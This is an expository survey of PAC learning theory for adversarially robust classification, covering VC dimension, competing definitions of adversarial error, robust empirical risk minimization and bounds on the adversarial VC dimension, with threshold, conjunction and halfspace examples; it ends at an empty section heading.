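# PAC learnability and complexity measures for adversarially robust classification

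## What does it mean to learn a classifier that withstands perturbed inputs?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical image. In adversarially robust classification, the label must stay correct even after an adversary alters the input within stated limits, for example by shifting every pixel of the image by a small amount. The subject drew wide attention from 2013 on, when researchers showed that alterations too faint for people to notice could make neural networks mislabel images. Learning theorists study algorithms that receive labelled examples and a family of candidate classifiers. They ask how many examples an algorithm needs before its output withstands the adversary on inputs outside the training set, and what kind of algorithm can achieve this.

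Theorists proved decades ago that, without an adversary, the VC dimension of a family of classifiers determines how much data is enough to learn it. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that in the worst case robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. Their algorithms train many classifiers on parts of the data and take a majority vote. Practitioners mostly train a single network, which can be robust on its training set but much less robust on new data, so the theorem leaves much about deep networks unexplained.

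### Ordinary learning

These results build on the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974) and Valiant (1984). In the version used in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), an unknown probability distribution P generates pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, here −1 or +1. The learner receives n independent draws from P and outputs a classifier h. The ordinary risk of h, written err(h), is the probability that h(x) ≠ y on a fresh pair from P. The learner can't compute err(h) because P is unknown, but it can compute the training error, which is the fraction of the n examples that h gets wrong.

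Suppose the inputs are real numbers and the training set has negative examples at 0 and 1 and positive examples at 3 and 4. A threshold classifier with cut t labels x positive when x ≥ t and negative otherwise. It has zero training error whenever 1 < t ≤ 3.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses a classifier with the lowest training error, and it can fail badly if the choice of classifiers is unrestricted. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with the task of predicting which papayas taste good. One candidate rule repeats the known verdict on every papaya already tasted and predicts "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty, its true error is one half. The remedy is to choose only from a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed before looking at the data, such as the thresholds.

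Even then no guarantee can be absolute, because the newcomer might by bad luck taste only bad papayas on an island where most are good. The PAC definition therefore has two tolerances, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the learner's error must be within ε of the error of the best classifier in H. The sample complexity of H is the smallest n for which some learner achieves this for every distribution P. The learner may be designed around H, but it must handle every P with the same n.

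In the realizable setting, some member of H has zero risk, so the learner aims for a risk of at most ε. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the learner's risk is compared with that of the best member of H.

For a finite class H of |H| classifiers in the realizable setting, the proof that ERM works is short. Call a classifier bad if its risk exceeds ε. A given bad classifier labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). The probability that any bad classifier in H labels all n examples correctly is therefore at most |H|·e^(−εn), which is at most δ when n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With a thousand classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a hundred examples are enough. The bound does not depend on how complicated the distribution or the inputs are.

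There are infinitely many thresholds, so the size of the class is uninformative. The number of labelings matters instead, and on any n distinct points thresholds produce only n + 1 of the 2^n possible labelings. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension captures this. A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labeling of the set, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold labels the left point positive and the right one negative, so d = 1.

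A finite VC dimension makes learning possible because, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most on the order of n^d labelings of n points. The proof applies this bound to the training set together with an imagined second sample of the same size. The argument for finite classes then works, because e^(−εn) shrinks faster than any polynomial in n grows. Finite VC dimension is also necessary. Suppose H shatters a set of 2n points, P is uniform over that set, and the labels are chosen at random. After n examples, at least half the points remain unseen and the learner can only guess their labels, so its average risk is at least 1/4, although some member of H has risk zero. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters such sets for every n, so no number of examples suffices.

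The precise rates matter later as a baseline for robust learning. In the realizable setting, ERM needs at most a constant times (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, a classical bound that *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) compares with the optimum. The optimal bound lacks the log(1/ε) factor on d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) achieved this bound with a more elaborate learner, closing a decades-old gap. In the agnostic setting, the sample complexity rises to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which plain ERM attains.

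For thresholds, a direct calculation gives a sharper bound on the sample size. Suppose some cut c has zero risk. ERM returns a cut between the highest negative and the lowest positive training point, and its risk can exceed ε only if no training point falls in an interval of probability at least ε immediately on one side of c. With n examples, this happens with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 37 examples are enough.

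### Adding the adversary

The perturbation set U(x) contains every input that the adversary may put in place of x at test time. For images, the usual choice is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from its value in x by more than r. On the real line, it is the interval from x − r to x + r. The theory places few restrictions on U. The set U(x) must be non-empty, and the learner must know U.

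The robust risk of a classifier is

R(h) = the probability, over (x, y) from P, that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y.

If h misclassifies even one z in U(x), that counts as an error, however unlikely that z would be by chance. When U(x) = {x}, the robust risk equals the ordinary risk, and whenever U(x) includes x, the robust risk is at least as large as the ordinary one. The definition applies the label y of the original x to every point in U(x), which some other definitions of adversarial error do not do.

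Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), the direct analogue of ERM, picks a member of H that makes robust errors on the fewest training examples. In the threshold example with r = 0.5, the negative point at 1 can move up to 1.5 and the positive point at 3 can move down to 2.5. A cut therefore has zero robust training error exactly when it lies above 1.5 and no higher than 2.5. This interval is half as long as the one without an adversary, which ran from 1 to 3.

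With r = 1.2 it no longer is, because the perturbation set of 1 now reaches up to 2.2 and that of 3 reaches down to 1.8. An input at 2 may have come from either example, so no function, however complex, can be robustly correct on both. RERM makes one robust error out of four, at the point 1 if the cut is between 1.2 and 1.8, or at the point 3 if it is between 2.2 and 2.8. A cut at 2, the obvious choice when there is no adversary, makes a robust error on both middle points. Suppose P puts equal weight on these four examples. Then the ordinary problem is realizable and free of noise, while the robust problem is agnostic, with a best possible robust risk of 1/4. The agnostic setting can therefore arise in robust learning from the geometry of U alone.

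Robust learning of thresholds reduces to ordinary learning. A negative point x is a robust error exactly when x + r ≥ t, and a positive point exactly when x − r < t. So one can shift every negative training point up by r and every positive one down by r, then learn an ordinary threshold from the shifted data. The bound of 37 examples holds unchanged for robust risk. This works because the adversary's best move is the same against every threshold. In richer classes, the most damaging perturbed input z depends on the classifier under attack, and Montasser (2023) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, that robust learning cannot in general be recast as ordinary learning with a modified class or loss.

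Exact RERM is infeasible for neural networks. Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, approximates it by searching for a damaging z near each training input and adjusting the network's parameters to label that z correctly. The result is only approximate because the search may miss the worst z and the optimizer minimizes a smooth surrogate instead of the count of robust errors. Montasser therefore treats adversarial training as a heuristic for RERM, so a theorem about RERM describes the ideal that adversarial training approximates.

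The n training examples are clean, independent draws from P, and the adversary changes only the test inputs. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, distinguish this problem from learning on an adversarial training set, which has its own models, such as malicious noise and data poisoning. On the line, a test-time adversary with r = 0.5 might present the positive point 3 as 2.5. A poisoner might instead add a negative example at 3.5 to the training data and so distort the learner's choice of cut. A learner that handles test-time attacks may have no defence against poisoning.

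### Uniform convergence, proper and improper learners

The usual argument that a small robust error on the training set implies a small robust risk relies on uniform convergence, which means that, with enough data, the two quantities are within ε of each other for every h in H at once. The robust risk of RERM's output is then at most ε above its training error, which is no larger than the training error of the best member of H. That member's training error is in turn at most ε above its own robust risk. RERM's output therefore has a robust risk within 2ε of the best member's, in both the realizable and agnostic settings.

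For a finite class H, uniform convergence holds under any perturbation set, because a robust error is still a yes-or-no event on each example. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples suffice. For a thousand classifiers with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 530 examples. The bound grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε because it does not assume realizability.

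Robust learning differs from ordinary learning when H is infinite. The VC dimension bounds how many ways H can label n points, but uniform convergence needs a bound on how many patterns of robust error H can produce on n examples. When the perturbation sets are infinite, the VC dimension no longer bounds the number of these patterns, and uniform convergence can fail. As Montasser points out in the thesis, uniform convergence is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning, so even without it, a learner other than RERM may succeed.

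A robust learner may have to output a classifier outside the class H. A proper learner, such as ERM or RERM, always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output any classifier, typically a majority vote over members of H. Voting adds nothing for thresholds, since the majority of three cuts is the middle cut. But for intervals on the line, voting can produce a classifier outside the class. Suppose three classifiers label the points in [0, 1], [2, 3] and [0, 3] positive, respectively. Their majority vote is positive on [0, 1] and [2, 3] and negative in between, which no single interval can match.

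In ordinary learning, allowing a learner to be improper, meaning it can output a classifier outside the hypothesis class, helps little. According to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), ERM's realizable bound is the best that proper learners can achieve in general, and improper learners remove only the logarithmic factor. In robust learning, allowing improper learners can determine whether learning is possible. Montasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 that an improper learner can learn robustly but no proper learner can, even with unlimited data.

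The dual VC dimension d* controls how many classifiers a vote needs to approximate the vote of a much larger collection at every point simultaneously. It is the VC dimension after points and classifiers swap roles, so that each point x labels a classifier h with the value h(x). For thresholds, d* = 1, because no point is positive under the higher of two thresholds and negative under the lower. In general, d* is below 2^(d+1), and for many natural classes it equals d or is polynomial in d.

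### Notation

Symbols differ between papers. Montasser and colleagues write γ for the radius, while Hanneke and Shaeiri write ρ and use the labels 0 and 1. Both papers write m for the number of examples. The table gives one set of symbols and their values in the threshold example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Threshold example |
|---|---|---|
| P | distribution of the pair (x, y) | unknown |
| n | number of training examples | 4 |
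| N | number of input coordinates | 1 |
| H | hypothesis class | all cuts t |
| U(x) | perturbation set of x | interval from x − r to x + r |
| r | perturbation radius | 0.5 or 1.2 |
| k | perturbations per example, when finite | infinite |
| d | VC dimension of H | 1 |
| d* | dual VC dimension of H | 1 |
| ε | target excess risk | 0.1 |
| δ | permitted probability of failure | 0.05 |

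## How does the definition of adversarial error change what can be learned?

The robust risk defined so far counts an error whenever some z in U(x) receives a label other than y, the label of the original input x. If the adversary can move x far enough, the true label of z may differ from y, and a classifier that labels z correctly counts as wrong. Theorists also use two other definitions of adversarial error, and under one of them, hypothesis classes that are easy to learn robustly in the original sense become impossible to learn.

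### Three definitions

Assume that a true concept c gives every input its correct label, including inputs that P never generates, so that y = c(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by the label with which each one compares the prediction h(z):

- corrupted-instance risk = the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x);
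- error-region risk = the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z);
- prediction-change risk = the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x).

Other authors call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball" and the error-region version "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within distance r of x.

The three risks differ even for threshold classifiers. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 5, let the true label be positive when x ≥ 2, and let the adversary move x by at most r = 0.5. A classifier that predicts positive when x ≥ 3 mislabels the inputs from 2 up to 3. The adversary can move any input between 1.5 and 3.5 into that interval, so the error-region risk is 2/5. It can push positive inputs below 3 if they lie between 2 and 3.5, so the corrupted-instance risk is 1.5/5. It can change the prediction only for inputs within 0.5 of 3, so the prediction-change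 risk is 1/5.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Corrupted instance | Error region | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut at 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| cut at 2 (the true concept) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| always negative | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

A classifier that ignores its input has the lowest prediction-change risk. The true concept has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.2, and no classifier has a lower one, because inputs x and x + 1 on opposite sides of the true cut can both be perturbed to x + 0.5.

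If c is constant on U(x) for every x that P generates, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal for every h. The prediction-change risk also equals them if h labels all unperturbed inputs correctly. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, assume that the condition on c holds for images and speech, where small perturbations usually don't change a person's judgement. When the condition fails, either the corrupted-instance risk or the error-region risk can be larger.

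With the corrupted-instance risk, a learner can check a training example for a robust error using only h and y, whereas the error-region risk requires c(z) at unlabelled points. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines all three versions and prefers the corrupted-instance loss for this reason. This loss is also well defined in the agnostic setting, where there may be no true concept.

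Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) use parity functions in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* to show a drawback of the corrupted-instance definition. A parity function labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. Flipping the bit at any one of those positions changes the true label, so under this definition the true concept has a risk of 1 against itself. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer the error-region definition, under which the true concept always has risk zero.

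### A classifier that looks robust under two definitions

Diochnos and colleagues measured how much the definitions differ for a simple learning algorithm. A monotone conjunction labels a bit string positive when every bit in a chosen set equals 1. The algorithm, FIND-S, starts with the conjunction of all N bits and drops each bit that equals 0 in a positive example. With N = 100 and uniformly random strings, they gave it 7,232 examples, enough to guarantee an ordinary risk of at most 1% with probability 95%. They then counted how many bits an adversary must flip on average to cause an error.

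When the target contains 20 or more bits, positive strings are so rare that the training set almost never includes one, and FIND-S returns the conjunction it started with, which is negative on virtually every input. This classifier's ordinary risk is below one in ten thousand. To change its prediction, the adversary must turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes about 50 flips. The corrupted-instance definition gives nearly the same figure. Under the error-region definition, the adversary only has to turn the zeros among the target's bits into ones, because the true label then becomes positive while the prediction stays negative. This takes about 10 flips for a target of 20 bits, so the classifier seems five times as robust under the other two definitions.

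### Any constant error is fatal on random bit strings

For the error-region risk, Diochnos and colleagues proved a limit on robustness that applies to every classifier and every concept when the inputs are uniformly random N-bit strings. If the ordinary risk is 1%, an adversary who flips 1.17√N bits can raise the risk to 50%, and one who flips 2.34√N bits can raise it to 99%. These constants hold in the limit of large N; the bounds that hold for every N are 1.52√N and 3.04√N. For a string of 10,000 bits, 1.17√N is 117 flips, or about 1% of the string.

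The proof considers the error region, the set of strings on which h and c differ. A perturbation succeeds if it lands in this region, so the robust risk is the probability that a random string is within r flips of it. By a classical isoperimetric inequality, among regions of a given size, the set of strings within r flips is smallest when the region is a Hamming ball, such as the set of all strings with few ones. The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √N/2, and a ball with probability 1% contains the strings whose number of ones is at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. An adversary can therefore reach this ball from half of all strings with about 1.17√N flips.

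The bound does not apply to a classifier identical to c, because its error region is empty. For any other classifier, the formula for all N implies that a budget of r flips raises the risk to at least 50% whenever the ordinary risk is e^(−2r²/N) or more. A robust learner must therefore reduce its ordinary risk below that level. The theorem does not cover the distributions that generate images or speech.

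Diochnos and colleagues (2019) used this requirement to derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed. Their argument requires a class in which some pairs of concepts differ only with very small probability. Conjunctions and halfspaces (classifiers that split the input space along a flat boundary) both qualify.

For a sample of n examples, one can choose two concepts that disagree with probability about 1/(100n). With probability at least 99%, no training example falls where they disagree, so the learner cannot tell which one is true. For at least one of them, the learner's ordinary risk is therefore of order 1/n or more with probability close to one half. An adversary with a budget of order √(N·log n) can move 99% of inputs into an error region of that size. To withstand a budget r, the learner therefore needs at least 2^(a·r²/N) examples for some constant a > 0. This exceeds every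 polynomial in N once r reaches about √N·log N.

The same bound holds for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs under Euclidean perturbations, with distances scaled so that a typical input has length about N. By contrast, *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) shows that a test-time adversary does not raise the sample complexity of halfspaces under the corrupted-instance definition.

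The lower bound becomes an impossibility result if the adversary can also delete a small fraction of the training examples, on the order of 1/poly(N). It deletes every example on which the two concepts disagree, so no sample size is enough for the learner. The adversary needs a test-time budget of only about √N, up to a logarithmic factor.

### One flipped bit is enough when the distribution is arbitrary

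These lower bounds hold even for smooth distributions. PAC learning requires success under every distribution, and Gourdeau and colleagues proved that this is impossible under the error-region definition, even when the adversary can flip only one bit.

The simplest example uses dictators, which are classifiers that copy one bit of the input. Let c₁ copy the first bit and c₂ the second, and let P generate only strings whose first two bits are equal. Every training example then has the same label under both classifiers. But flipping either of the first two bits produces a string on which c₁ and c₂ disagree, so any classifier h must disagree with one of them there. The error-region risks of h against c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/2. More data does not help, because the learner needs to know the target's labels on strings that P never generates.

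Ordinary learning is easy here because either dictator has an ordinary risk of zero. The problem is also trivial under the corrupted-instance definition, because the adversary can always flip the bit that a dictator copies. Every dictator therefore has a robust risk of 1, and any output does as well as the best member of the class.

The general theorem covers every class on bit strings. A learner can succeed with polynomially many examples under all distributions only if the class is trivial, meaning that it contains either one concept or two that differ on every input. The proof uses a distribution that gives every string positive probability, so excluding strings that never occur would not help the learner.

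### Conjunctions and the log N threshold

When the distribution is restricted, whether robust learning is possible depends on the adversary's budget r. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that under the uniform distribution, polynomially many examples are enough to robustly learn monotone conjunctions if r grows no faster than log N, but not if it grows faster. The positive result also holds for log-Lipschitz distributions, under which strings that differ in one bit have probabilities within a constant factor α of each other.

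The negative result can be shown with two conjunctions of length 2r that share no bits. A random string satisfies a given one with probability 2^(−2r), so a sample much smaller than 2^(2r) will probably contain only negative examples and give no information about which conjunction is true. About half of all strings have at least r ones among the 2r bits of the second conjunction. On nearly all of these, the adversary can satisfy the second conjunction with at most r flips while leaving the first unsatisfied. Each conjunction therefore has an error-region risk of at least about 1/2 when the other is the true concept, so whatever the learner outputs will fail on one of them.

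With r = 10, even 360,000 random examples have a 50% chance of all being negative. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) showed in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that, for any κ < 2 and sufficiently large N, robustly learning monotone conjunctions, or any class that contains them, such as halfspaces, needs at least 2^(κr) examples. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number proportional to N. Their lower bound grows exponentially in r, whereas the bound of Diochnos and colleagues covers a wider family of classes but is uninformative until r is about √N.

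The same paper extends the positive result to k-decision lists. A k-decision list is a sequence of rules, each pairing a label with a conjunction of at most k conditions on single bits, and it outputs the label of the first rule whose conjunction holds. The paper runs an ordinary learner to very high accuracy, so the region where its output differs from the target splits into pieces of tiny probability. In the simplest case, each piece is a single conjunction. Under a log-Lipschitz distribution, a conjunction of tiny probability must contain many bits, so an adversary who can flip log N bits can rarely satisfy it.

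The sample bound is polynomial in N, but its degree is of order k·8^k·(1 + α)^(2k²), an expression that equals 32,768 for k = 2 under the uniform distribution. The theorem therefore distinguishes what can be learned from what cannot, but does not give a usable sample size. It also leaves open whether every sample-efficient ordinary learner is automatically robust to log N flips under the uniform distribution, as was the case for every class studied by then.

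### Asking questions near the training data

The obstacle is that the learner does not know c around the training points, so one remedy is to let it ask. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of query. One, the local membership query, returns the true label of a chosen point near a training example. Under the uniform distribution, these queries do not change the log N threshold for conjunctions or any class that contains them, and the total number of examples and queries remains exponential in r.

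A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier h, and the oracle returns whether h agrees with c everywhere within distance λ of a training example, along with a point of disagreement if it does not. When λ is smaller than r, learning under arbitrary distributions remains impossible for a wide variety of classes, however large the sample. When λ = r, the learner can carry out RERM for the error-region risk and succeed under every distribution. The number of examples it needs is logarithmic in the size of the class or linear in the VC dimension of the robust loss. Nobody has such an oracle in practice, but an attack that finds points where h differs from c would serve as an imperfect one, which makes the method a form of adversarial training.

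### Redefining robust error to remove the conflict with accuracy

Networks trained for robustness usually lose accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a trade-off exists in a simple setting. The corrupted-instance definition can produce a trade-off even for thresholds. Suppose inputs just above the true cut at 2 in the earlier example are twice as common as inputs just below it. The cut with the lowest corrupted-instance risk is then 1.5, because its robust errors all fall on the rarer negative inputs. But this cut mislabels every unperturbed input between 1.5 and 2.

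*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the definition of robust error. The usual definition rewards a model for giving the same output throughout the ball, even where the true label probabilities change. The proposed replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's output at each perturbed point z with the true label probabilities at z. When labels are deterministic, the error-region risk makes the same comparison, so the cut at 2 again has zero risk.

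One objection is that the learner does not know the true label probabilities at perturbed points, and the dictator example shows that random examples may never reveal them. A definition of this kind therefore gives up the guarantees that hold for arbitrary distributions. A second objection is that image classification may not need the change. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in standard data sets lie well apart, and proved that a classifier whose output varies slowly can then be both robust and accurate. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods. Their evidence comes from finite data sets, which cannot rule out overlap in the underlying distribution, and a proof that a good classifier exists does not show that a learner can find it. Their results still weaken the case for blaming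 the definition in image classification.

### The definition used from here on

The remaining sections use the corrupted-instance definition, which is the robust risk R(h) introduced at the start. This definition doesn't require a true concept, so Hanneke and Shaeiri specify a learning problem by H and U alone. Some variants still compare predictions with the original label but relax the requirement. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) measures the learner against the best classifier for a larger perturbation set, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires correctness on most perturbations instead of all.

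The positive results for VC classes do not extend to the error-region risk. For example, dictators on N bits form a finite class, so a learner can learn them robustly in the corrupted-instance sense under any distribution, but an adversary that flips one bit defeats every learner in the error-region sense. The proofs for VC classes require the learner to check robust errors on its training set, which it cannot do under the error-region risk because it lacks labels for the perturbed points.

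Lower bounds fail to transfer in the other direction. Against either conjunction in the hard pair of length 2r, the classifier that always answers "negative" has a corrupted-instance risk of only 2^(−2r), about one in a million for r = 10. The problem that was hard to learn therefore has a nearly perfect solution under this definition, and that solution requires no data. The true conjunction has a corrupted-instance risk of at least 1/2 against itself.

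If c is constant on every perturbation set that occurs, the two risks are equal, so a learner that succeeds under the corrupted-instance definition also succeeds under the error-region definition. Gourdeau and colleagues used this to prove a computational hardness result that holds under both. They start from a class that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit. An adversary who can flip k bits can corrupt that bit but cannot change the majority among the copies of any input bit, so the true label stays the same and a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem.

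## When is it enough to minimize robust error on the training set?

Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) succeeds whenever uniform convergence holds. For an infinite class H, uniform convergence depends on the number of robust error patterns H can produce on a sample, which the VC dimension of H does not always bound. Applying the definition of VC dimension to errors instead of labels gives a dimension that bounds this number.

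### The robust loss class

Each classifier h in H has a loss function, which takes a labelled example (x, y) and returns 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. These functions form the robust loss class. The class shatters a set of labelled examples if, for every subset, some h makes robust errors on exactly that subset. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal named the size of the largest shattered set the adversarial VC dimension, written D below.

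Their own definition starts from a corrupted version of h, which returns −1 if h labels all of U(x) negative, +1 if h labels all of U(x) positive, and a third value meaning "always wrong" if h gives both labels. The ordinary risk of the corrupted classifier equals the robust risk of h. Without an adversary, the third value never occurs, so h errs on (x, +1) exactly when it is right on (x, −1), and D equals d. With an adversary, h can err on both, so the same inputs may form a shattered set under one choice of labels but not under another.

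For thresholds, D = 1. As the threshold varies, the robust loss on an example x changes only once, at x + r if the example is negative and at x − r if it is positive. Two examples therefore split the possible thresholds into at most three intervals, which give at most three loss patterns, and shattering requires four.

### From a finite dimension to a guarantee

If D is finite, the proof for ordinary learning works with robust errors in place of wrong labels.

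1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from P. The error rate of h on this sample is close to its robust risk, so it is enough to compare the error rates of h on the two samples.
2. For each i, toss a coin and swap the i-th examples of the two samples if it lands heads. The swaps do not change the joint distribution, so the difference between the two error rates behaves like an average of n terms with random signs. For one fixed pattern of errors on the 2n examples, this average exceeds ε with probability at most about e^(−cnε²), where c is a constant.
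3. Add up these probabilities over all patterns. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (2en/D)^D of them, where e ≈ 2.718. The total is about (2en/D)^D·e^(−cnε²), which tends to zero as n grows.

If D is infinite, there may be 2^(2n) patterns, and for small ε the sum in the last step does not shrink. If D is finite, uniform convergence holds and RERM succeeds. Cullina and colleagues state the sufficient sample size as a constant times (D·log(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². A sharper version of the third step removes the log(D/ε) factor, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the order (D + log(1/δ))/ε² as both an upper and a lower bound. The lower bound applies to uniform convergence but can't apply to robust learning in general, because Montasser and colleagues proved that some classes with infinite D are learnable by other means.

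In the realizable setting, RERM makes no robust errors on the training set, which allows a simpler calculation. A classifier with robust risk above ε will usually make at least εn/2 errors on the second sample. The coin tosses put all of these errors in the second sample with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). The probability that RERM's robust risk exceeds ε is therefore at most

2 × (number of error patterns on 2n examples) × 2^(−εn/2),

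provided that n is at least 8/ε.

### Halfspaces keep their dimension

A halfspace labels x by the sign of a·x − b, where a is a vector of N weights and b is a number. The class of all halfspaces has VC dimension N + 1. Suppose the adversary can add to x any vector v from a set B that is closed, convex and symmetric about the origin, such as a ball of radius r in one of the usual norms. Cullina and colleagues proved that D is also N + 1 if B is bounded.

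1. The adversary wants to reduce the margin y(a·x − b). The most it can subtract is the largest value of a·v over B, written s(a), which is the same at every x. If the adversary can shift every pixel by up to r, s(a) is r times the sum of the absolute weights. The halfspace is robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when y(a·x − b) > s(a).
2. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number does not change the halfspace, so one can rescale them until s(a) = 1. Constant classifiers, for which a = 0, need no separate treatment, because a halfspace with a very distant boundary makes the same errors on any finite sample.
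3. Take n labelled examples and let m_i = y_i(a·x_i − b). Each m_i is linear in the N + 1 numbers that make up a and b. All the possible vectors (m_1, …, m_n) therefore lie in a linear subspace of dimension at most N + 1.
4. If n is at least N + 2, some nonzero vector w satisfies Σ w_i·m_i = 0 for every halfspace. Choose the sign of w so that Σ w_i ≥ 0. Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct on exactly the examples with w_i > 0. Then m_i − 1 is positive on those examples and at most zero on the rest, so Σ w_i(m_i − 1) > 0. But this sum equals −Σ w_i, which is at most zero. No halfspace produces this pattern, so D ≤ N + 1.

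The lower bound uses the origin and one point on each of the N axes. If the points are far enough apart, each subset can be separated from the rest by a halfspace with a margin larger than the adversary can overcome.

Without an adversary, the condition for a correct label is m_i > 0 instead of m_i > 1, and the rest of the argument is the same. For images with 3,072 coordinates, D is 3,073 at every radius, but the radius affects the lowest robust risk any halfspace can reach. How hard it is to compute a good robust halfspace is a separate question.

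D can fall below d if B is unbounded. Suppose the input has two coordinates and the adversary can set the second to any value. Every halfspace that gives weight to the second coordinate then makes a robust error on every example. The remaining halfspaces are thresholds on the first coordinate, in either direction, so D is 2 instead of 3. In general, D equals N + 1 − q, where q is the dimension of the largest linear subspace inside B. For a halfspace classifier that reads 100 measurements, 40 of which the adversary controls completely, D = 61. The lower D doesn't help the learner, because it results from most halfspaces making a robust error on every example.

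D can also exceed d by any amount. For every N, Cullina and colleagues constructed a class with VC dimension 1 and D at least N.

### Finite perturbation sets

Suppose every U(x) contains at most k inputs. The n training examples then have at most nk perturbed versions between them. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H can label nk points in at most (enk/d)^d ways, and each labeling fixes which of the n examples are robust errors. To shatter n examples, H must produce 2^n error patterns, so

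2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d, which means n ≤ d·log₂(enk/d).

D is therefore at most of order d·log k. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) uses the same argument with a slightly looser count and gets d·log(dk).

Earlier bounds grew much faster with k. In the first version of *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018), Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour treated robust learning as a zero-sum game between a learner and an adversary with k options per input. They extended Feige and colleagues' 2015 method for finite classes. That method needed a number of examples proportional to 1/ε⁴, while their bound was of order d·k·log(k)/ε². Their learner outputs a mixture of classifiers, but Montasser and colleagues point out that the analysis also covers RERM because it relies on uniform convergence.

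The factor k comes from how they counted patterns. They numbered the perturbations of each input from 1 to k and treated the labels at each position as a separate class of VC dimension at most d. The robust loss is the maximum of the losses at the k positions. This count allows a different classifier at each position, so it can be as large as (en/d)^(dk). But the same classifier h labels all k positions, which reduces the exponent from dk to d.

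For d = 10 and k = 1,000, the inequality above holds for n = 153 but not for n = 154, so D is at most 153. The table compares the two ways of counting. Its last column uses the realizable bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Count | Patterns on n examples | Bound on D | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | (en/d)^d | 10 | about 2,150 |
| one classifier for all k positions | (enk/d)^d | 153 | about 4,350 |
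| a separate classifier at each position | (en/d)^(dk) | about 153,000 | about 4.2 million |

With the better count, a thousand perturbations per example only double the amount of data that suffices. This amount grows more slowly than the bound on D because the calculation for ordinary learning already includes a logarithm of n, and log k is added to it.

The main bound in the journal version of Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) is of order d·k/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so it still grows about linearly with k. But Montasser credits that version with a bound for the realizable case of order d·log(k)/ε, also up to logarithmic factors, from a single run of RERM.

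A better counting argument cannot remove the log k factor from the bound on D. Cullina and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 in which each input has k = 3^N perturbations and D is at least N = log₃ k. A different learner, which uses bagging, can still learn from a number of examples that does not depend on k.

Digital images have finite perturbation sets. If the adversary can shift each of 3,072 pixel values by up to 8 of its 256 levels, then k is at most 17^3072 and log₂ k is at most about 12,600. Any class with finite VC dimension on such images therefore has finite D, and an infinite D is possible only when inputs are continuous or of unlimited size. But the bound is about 12,600 times d, which is too large to explain why RERM would work with a realistic amount of data.

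### Which natural classes have a known dimension?

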